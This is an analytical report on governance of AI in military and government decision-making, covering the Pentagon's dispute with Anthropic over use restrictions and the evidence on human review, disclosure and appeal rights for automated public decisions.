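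For now the second designation stands. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than the two prohibitions in the court record. Other parts of the government have continued to work with Anthropic. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws in software.

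### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. He added that the department already reflected these principles in law and policy.

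This sounds close to what Anthropic had asked for, but a clause that follows existing law and policy may protect people only as long as both stay the same. The department can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons without asking Congress, and Anthropic wanted limits that would survive such a change. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor a few hours after Anthropic lost the government's business, and he later apologised for the message. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity.

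A supplier's limits are a weak safeguard if the government can buy a similar model elsewhere the same day. They work better if all the leading companies insist on them, but then a few executives would in effect be setting military policy.

### Is competition the reason?

Kulveit and colleagues would expect officials to loosen limits on AI because a rival might gain an advantage. Hegseth came closest to making that argument in his January strategy, where he called military AI a race and argued that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend.

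A general warning about a race doesn't show that a rival has dropped a particular safeguard. The memo that justified the designation describes a danger from Anthropic, and in Lin's detailed account of the case, officials never cite Chinese or Russian conduct as the reason for rejecting the two prohibitions. In their announcements, Trump and Hegseth objected to a company dictating terms to the military and didn't mention a foreign rival. Without evidence of what rivals do, nobody outside the government can check whether keeping the limits would put the United States at a disadvantage. The lack of evidence doesn't show that rivals are being careful, since they keep their practices secret.

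The competition argument is strong where a person cannot respond in time. A missile 20 kilometres away that travels at 700 metres a second arrives in about 29 seconds, so a navy that required a minute of human review before firing would lose ships. Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles.

The argument that a military needs AI to keep up with an enemy's faster weapons is much weaker for a list of suspected militants. If the army plans to strike a man at home, it often has ten more minutes to check who he is. In the officers' account of Lavender, the pressure came from the number of strikes commanders wanted, and Hamas was not competing with Israel to build a faster targeting system. The argument hardly applies to domestic surveillance. Officials could say they need AI to catch foreign spies, but an enemy's faster weapons are no reason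 to watch millions of their own citizens.

Rivals can also agree on limits. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which shows that competition doesn't automatically force states to remove people from a decision. But neither country can easily verify that the other is complying, and nuclear weapons are a special case because both sides fear an accidental war.

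The pressure for control fits the Anthropic dispute better, although Hegseth wanted to stop a supplier from limiting what his department could do, whereas leaders in the Chinese case wanted to control judges. War added urgency and clearly influenced the Washington court in April, but officials had demanded the new terms in autumn 2025, before the war with Iran. Competition may well have shaped their thinking without appearing in the documents, but the available evidence suggests it did more to speed up the adoption of military AI than to determine who could restrict it.

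### Elected governments or suppliers?

The best argument for the government is that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Another supplier might refuse to let its AI help defend an ally because it wanted to protect its sales in the attacking country. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Armed forces plan years ahead and need to know what their equipment will do.

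Anthropic can reply that it offered a product on terms the department was free to reject. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. A company also knows things about its model that its customers don't. It can state limits based on that knowledge without taking over military decisions, just as an aircraft maker can state the maximum height at which its plane flies safely.

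That comparison works for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's main claim was that Claude was not reliable enough. The department could test the claim, and the limit could change as the technology improved. Surveillance is different, because Claude might do it very well. How much the state may learn about its citizens is a political question, and a company has no special authority to answer it.

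Allowing "all lawful uses" also gives elected representatives little say if the law is out of date. For example, if an agency may lawfully read anyone's public posts and buy records of where phones have been, it could use a language model to combine this information for everyone in the country instead of a few suspects, even though no legislature voted for that. The department's own lawyers would also decide what counts as lawful, often in secret.

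Congress is the right body to set both limits. It could define mass surveillance, require a human decision before certain kinds of attack, and apply the same rules to every supplier. Until it does, a supplier's refusal is a poor substitute but has some value, because it can make a hidden disagreement public. Few people outside the Pentagon would have discussed the phrase "any lawful use" if every company had accepted it quietly. Lin's ruling therefore matters beyond Anthropic, because if officials can ruin one company for objecting in public, the next will probably keep quiet.

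### Soldiers who refuse orders

Anyone who wants to use an army against its own people needs soldiers who will obey. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always succeed. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The government replaced him, and other officers carried out the order.

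These cases explain why Kulveit and colleagues worry about automated weapons. If an illegal operation needs 50 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops or exposes it, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. If AI reduces the number to five people, the chance falls to 23%. Real soldiers influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but needing fewer people still leaves the government with fewer who might object.

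Disobedience can also be dangerous. Soldiers who refuse the lawful orders of an elected government may be starting a coup, and frightened or vengeful troops commit crimes that a machine might not. A weapon that followed the laws of war exactly would be better than many human armies, but nobody has shown that such a weapon exists, and the people who configured one could program it to ignore those laws.

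An AI model could be trained to refuse illegal orders, which would restore part of the check. But every copy of the model would probably judge an order the same way, so its developer would have enormous influence over what counted as illegal. The Washington court's majority had a similar worry when it accepted that Anthropic might build its own preferences into Claude. If the government trained the model itself, the refusals would protect citizens only from orders the government had already decided never to give.

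Keeping a person in the process doesn't solve this if the person has no real opportunity to refuse. The officers who described Lavender could have rejected a target, but in 20 seconds they had little chance of finding a reason to. A law could require that several people from separate chains of command approve any use of armed force inside the country, and that each of them have the evidence and enough time to read it. This would hardly weaken the military in a war against a foreign rival, because it would not slow down missile defence systems.

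## Human review, disclosure and the right to challenge a decision

Outside the military, too, laws on automated decisions rely heavily on a person to check the system's output. Usually they also require the agency to disclose that it uses the system and give the person affected a right to challenge the result.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Governments can use the last exception by passing such a law.

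Because of the word "solely", an agency could avoid the rule by having an official click "approve" and claiming that a person had decided. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Review by an Australian aged-care delegate would not meet this standard, because the delegate can only confirm the algorithm's funding level.

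In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related problem. The German credit agency SCHUFA sells banks a score that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that the banks made the actual decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost every consumer loan application.

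The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, the woman would have no rights under Article 22 against the company that knew how the score worked, and the bank, which had never seen the calculation, could not explain it.

The ruling could cover a good deal of what agencies call decision support, but it isn't clear how much. The Dutch childcare model probably didn't decide anyone's award, since officials still judged each selected case. A court could still ask whether selecting a family, which might delay its first payment for months, was a significant decision in itself. The ruling is harder to apply to a summary of an asylum interview, because the summary contains no score or recommendation.

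*Better together*, an article on human oversight in EU law, cites SCHUFA and a 2022 ruling on airline passengers as establishing a link between human intervention and fairness. In the passenger case, authorities automatically compared travellers' records with databases and risk criteria. The court noted that at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false matches when a person checked, and it required an individual check of every match. Human review clearly helped here, perhaps because the reviewers often had a narrow question to answer and other records to answer it with.

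The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates the conditions in which reviewers work. It classes many systems used in benefits, policing, migration and courts as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them. Agencies must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act mentions automation bias, though reviewers who know about the bias may still show it.

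Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, so an agency might argue that a tool for summarising case files isn't high-risk.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

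In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require that human involvement be meaningful. He argues that all of them depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests they can't. He thinks the policies therefore do harm by making faulty systems look safe and letting agencies and suppliers blame the frontline reviewer.

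Some of the later evidence is less discouraging. Three experiments in the Netherlands looked for automation bias. In the first, 605 people received a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Those who were told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than the others.

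The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background and had the same result. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either an algorithm or an expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective acceptance, in which people follow advice when it fits what they already believe. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective acceptance. The researchers suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then very recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study had no comparable group from before the scandal.

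These experiments also do not establish how well people resist bad advice. Someone who defers equally to experts and algorithms would show no difference between the two, but could still approve many mistakes.

*‘Just like I thought’* reports that Dutch police officers who tested a mock crime prediction system selectively followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and that explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Such officers may catch a faulty recommendation, but may also reject a correct one that would have overcome their prejudice.

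A larger European experiment suggests that human reviewers don't filter out discrimination in an AI system's advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the system was biased. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), a fair system reduced but did not eliminate gender bias in the final decisions, and it did not reduce bias by nationality.

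This result also shows why a high rate of disagreement is poor evidence that review works. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and a reviewer who can't tell right ones from wrong rejects 45% of them. On average she rejects 9 wrong recommendations and 36 right ones. Her review therefore raises the number of mistakes from 20 to 47.

People seem less prone to automation bias when they know the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of Green, though an expert in a study may have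 more time than an official with a long queue.

Small obstacles can also discourage reviewers from correcting an AI system's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. An office that requires a two-page form to reject a draft but only one click to accept it can therefore expect fewer rejections, even if the drafts get no better.

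### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Language models add a difficulty because they give their advice in fluent answers. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 hard multiple-choice questions about eligibility, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a doctor. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a suggested answer to every question, and the researchers controlled how many of the suggestions were right.

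| Accuracy of the suggestions | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The suggestions helped, even when many of them were wrong. But anyone in the last group who copied the chatbot every time would have scored at least 96%, so relying on their own judgement lowered the caseworkers' scores by about 20 percentage points. On the hardest questions, those with a perfect chatbot scored 65%, compared with 22% for the control group. Caseworkers also trusted wrong suggestions, which reduced their accuracy by two thirds on easy questions that the control group mostly got right.

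Gosciak and colleagues call the first failure an "underreliance plateau". It suggests that adding a person to a good system doesn't necessarily make it safer, and the second failure suggests that people can miss obvious mistakes. Both matter in practice because a real chatbot built for these caseworkers would have scored between 76% and 82% on the same tests, getting roughly one answer in five wrong.

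An important limit of the experiment is that the researchers asked the caseworkers not to consult other tools, including Google, so it mostly shows how well people judge a suggestion when they have nothing to check it against. A caseworker who can open the policy manual might reject far more of the wrong answers and accept more of the right ones. Another limit is that these caseworkers advise applicants and don't decide claims.

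Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a tool on past claims for unemployment benefit in Colorado. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator has to send them questions. The model suggested topics and drafted the questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. Adjudicators rated the tool highly, and its questions were much better than those in the old files.

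In the randomised trial, adjudicators with the tool did no better and no faster than colleagues handling the same kind of cases without it, though their work may have varied less from person to person. The earlier comparison with old files would probably have persuaded a less careful agency to buy the tool, but it was misleading, perhaps because staff in a trial have fewer interruptions and know that someone will grade their work.

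### What agencies disclose

People can hardly object to an automated decision if they don't know about it. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner searched the websites of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions under 64 statutes. Its report, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, published in January 2026, found that four agencies said they used automated decisions, nine mentioned the subject without saying whether they did, and ten didn't mention it. None had published a policy on automated decisions.

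The 19 agencies weren't necessarily hiding anything, since an agency may have the authority to automate decisions and not use it. The OAIC looked for outside evidence, such as news articles, but didn't ask the agencies what they did. Its summary counts two agencies that were probably automating decisions without disclosing it, though the table at the back of its report seems to show three. The public can't find out whether most of the others automate decisions.

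One of the regulators in the review had published a statement that it didn't use AI in decisions without human oversight, yet it used an automated system to calculate fees. The statement could still be true, because a simple calculator isn't AI. For the same reason, a duty to disclose only AI would not have covered Robodebt. The OAIC wants agencies to list every kind of automated decision, including the simplest.

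The four agencies that disclosed include the health department, which had a web page with basic information and brief examples. A few weeks after the review, the department launched its aged-care algorithm. A general statement that computers make some decisions would not have helped an older person work out why he had received too little.

Australia already has a sanction for poor disclosure, in principle. Under its Freedom of Information Act, an agency must not disadvantage someone by applying an unpublished rule if the person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about the rule. Robodebt recipients who confirmed their yearly income, unaware that the department would average it, seem to be the people this provision should protect, but people have to discover an unpublished rule before they can invoke the provision.

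Some governments publish lists of the AI systems they use, such as the American AI inventories. The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, and agencies have mostly contributed to it voluntarily. Britain made transparency records compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 records in January 2025. The EU's AI Act will add a database of high-risk systems, but the public won't be able to see the entries on policing and migration.

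Journalists and researchers can use these registers to look for systems worth investigating. But a claimant can't learn from them, or from the American inventories, whether a system handled her case. A sentence in the decision letter would help her more, and the aged-care bill that the Australian Senate passed would require one.

### Reasons, appeals and source code

People who know that a system was used in their case also need to know how it used their data. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated check had found her credit too weak. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula alone would not be enough. If the company that ran the check claimed trade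 secrecy, it had to show the information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

An explanation of this kind helps someone correct a mistake about herself, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else, but it is less likely to reveal a mistake in the program. Suppose a benefit is open to anyone who lives only on a state pension, but the programmer left widows' pensions off the list of pensions that qualify. A widow receives a letter saying she doesn't meet the income condition. She may assume this is correct, and even if she appeals and wins, the program will still refuse the next widow. Anyone who reads the code can see the missing line and knows it affects every widow who applies.

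In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court gave Civio, a foundation that campaigns for transparency, the right to see the source code of a government program called BOSCO. The program checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio had asked for the code in 2018 after finding that BOSCO was rejecting eligible people, including some widowed pensioners. The government refused, and two lower courts accepted its arguments about intellectual property and security. The Supreme Court overturned their rulings. It treated access to the code as part of the public's right to government information, which matters more as agencies leave decisions to software.

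The government's objections had some merit. Attackers might find weaknesses in published code, and a supplier may not want competitors to read its work. These objections were weaker for BOSCO, which the state had developed for its own use and which applies eligibility rules that are already public. Publishing the code of a fraud model would be riskier, because people could learn which answers avoid a check. Even then, a court or an independent expert could examine the model in confidence. The Hague court couldn't examine SyRI even in this way, which is one reason the state lost.

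BOSCO is also a rules-based algorithm, so its code contains the rules. An outsider would learn very little from a language model's code about why a particular summary left out a letter. They would need the prompt, the documents the model received, the exact version of the model and the summary itself, and ideally the chance to run the model again. An agency has to store all of this at the time of the decision, or a court that wants to follow the Spanish example will have nothing useful to order it to release.

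Civio spent seven years on the case, which few claimants could do alone. Individual appeals can also succeed without changing anything for anyone else, as happened for years when tribunals ruled against Robodebt.

### Three governments change the rules

In April 2025, American federal policy moved towards faster adoption of AI but kept several safeguards. A memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and let affected people seek human review and appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The memorandum dropped an earlier requirement to let people opt out of some AI-supported decisions where practicable.

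Much depends on whether an AI system counts as high-impact, meaning that its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. Each agency makes that judgement about its own systems, which is how ICE's address app was left out of the category. The SCHUFA test looks similar because it also depends on how heavily someone relies on the output, but in that case a court decided the question at the request of the person affected.

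Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The old law barred organisations from making significant decisions about people without human involvement, with some exceptions. Organisations may now make most such decisions this way, as long as they tell the people affected, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result.

Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. A claim for Personal Independence Payment consists largely of health data, so the looser rule alone wouldn't allow a computer to decide it, though the limits have an exception for decisions authorised by law. The Act defines a decision as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", which is clearer than "solely". Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, which could tighten or weaken the test.

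If a person checks a benefit refusal before it takes effect, a claimant refused by mistake may never miss a payment. If the claimant has to ask for the check, she goes without money in the meantime, and people who are ill or confused may never ask.

Australia is slowly moving towards more regulation. Its Attorney-General's Department has consulted on a legal framework for automated decisions across the government, which the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended in 2023. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) was "highly supportive" of the idea in its *AGD consultation paper use of automated decision making by government*. Under a narrower duty that starts earlier, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026, according to OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026). The Attorney-General's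 Department lists this duty alongside the existing one to publish operational information. Few people read privacy policies, and neither duty gives an official the power to change a result.

### What safeguards cost

Agencies do have reason to be cautious. Australia's Department of Education accepted the need for transparency about automated decisions but asked that any new publishing duties be "appropriate and well-targeted", because staff have to do the work. Staff who spend time describing a fee calculator have less time for claims.

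Slow decisions can also do great harm. Magesh and colleagues cite 2017 figures showing that injured American veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a disability appeal decision, and that an estimated 7% died while waiting. When unemployment claims surged during the pandemic, the share of benefits that states paid on time fell from 90% to 52%. Requiring a person to review every payment carefully would have made those queues longer.

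Human decisions aren't a reliable standard either. The same researchers cite error rates of 20 to 40% in a federal workers' compensation system, and report that 44% of refusals of food assistance are incorrect. Some of these incorrect refusals may be procedural faults, so the people refused weren't necessarily all entitled to help. Still, few people would defend a computer program that made mistakes at similar rates because it was fast.

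These errors don't justify removing review, though. US officials know a lot about errors in food assistance and unemployment benefits because auditors routinely check samples of decisions. Few agencies check their AI systems as thoroughly.

The staff time needed for careful review also depends on which decisions an agency chooses to review. An office that makes 10,000 decisions a year could spend 500 hours giving each one a three-minute check. It could spend the same time on 1,000 half-hour reviews, covering refusals, unusual cases and a random sample of everything else. The second plan leaves most approvals unchecked, and it won't suit decisions where any error could be fatal. But it does give reviewers time to read the file, when three minutes is barely enough for the summary.

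### What makes a review real

Time is the most basic condition for proper review, and an agency can reduce it by raising targets or cutting staff. A duty to review decisions therefore needs a workload limit. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, an official can do about 14 in a seven-hour day, so an agency that reports 60 a day per official cannot be checking them all properly.

The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the system. Explanations did not make the Dutch police trust the recommendations more, and the Los Angeles caseworkers had no manual to consult. An official checking an asylum summary needs the transcript, with references to the relevant pages. It would also help if she formed her own view first, as Wu and Lin suggest for Chinese judges, but doing this in every case would use up most of the time the system saves.

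A reviewer's authority has to cover both the law and the software, unlike that of the Dutch prosecutors who dealt with speeding fines. Reviewers should also be able to report a fault that affects other people. If an official corrects the same error in 30 files and nobody changes the program, the error remains in every affected file she doesn't see.

Finally, a reviewer must not face more work or a worse evaluation for disagreeing with the system than for agreeing with it. An agency that asks for written reasons only when she overrules the system puts her under a milder version of the pressure Chinese judges face. It could ask for a sentence of reasons in a random selection of all cases, including those where she agreed. It should also judge her by whether her decisions were right, not by how many she finished or how often she accepted the system's draft.

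An agency can check whether human review is working by planting errors in closed cases, as suggested for asylum summaries. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100 planted errors, they are probably missing between 30% and 50% of errors of that kind. The agency should also include correct drafts, since the caseworkers in Los Angeles lost many points by rejecting good advice. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public review and approval. This test would provide some of it, and repeating the test each year would show whether reviewers had become less attentive as they got used to the system.
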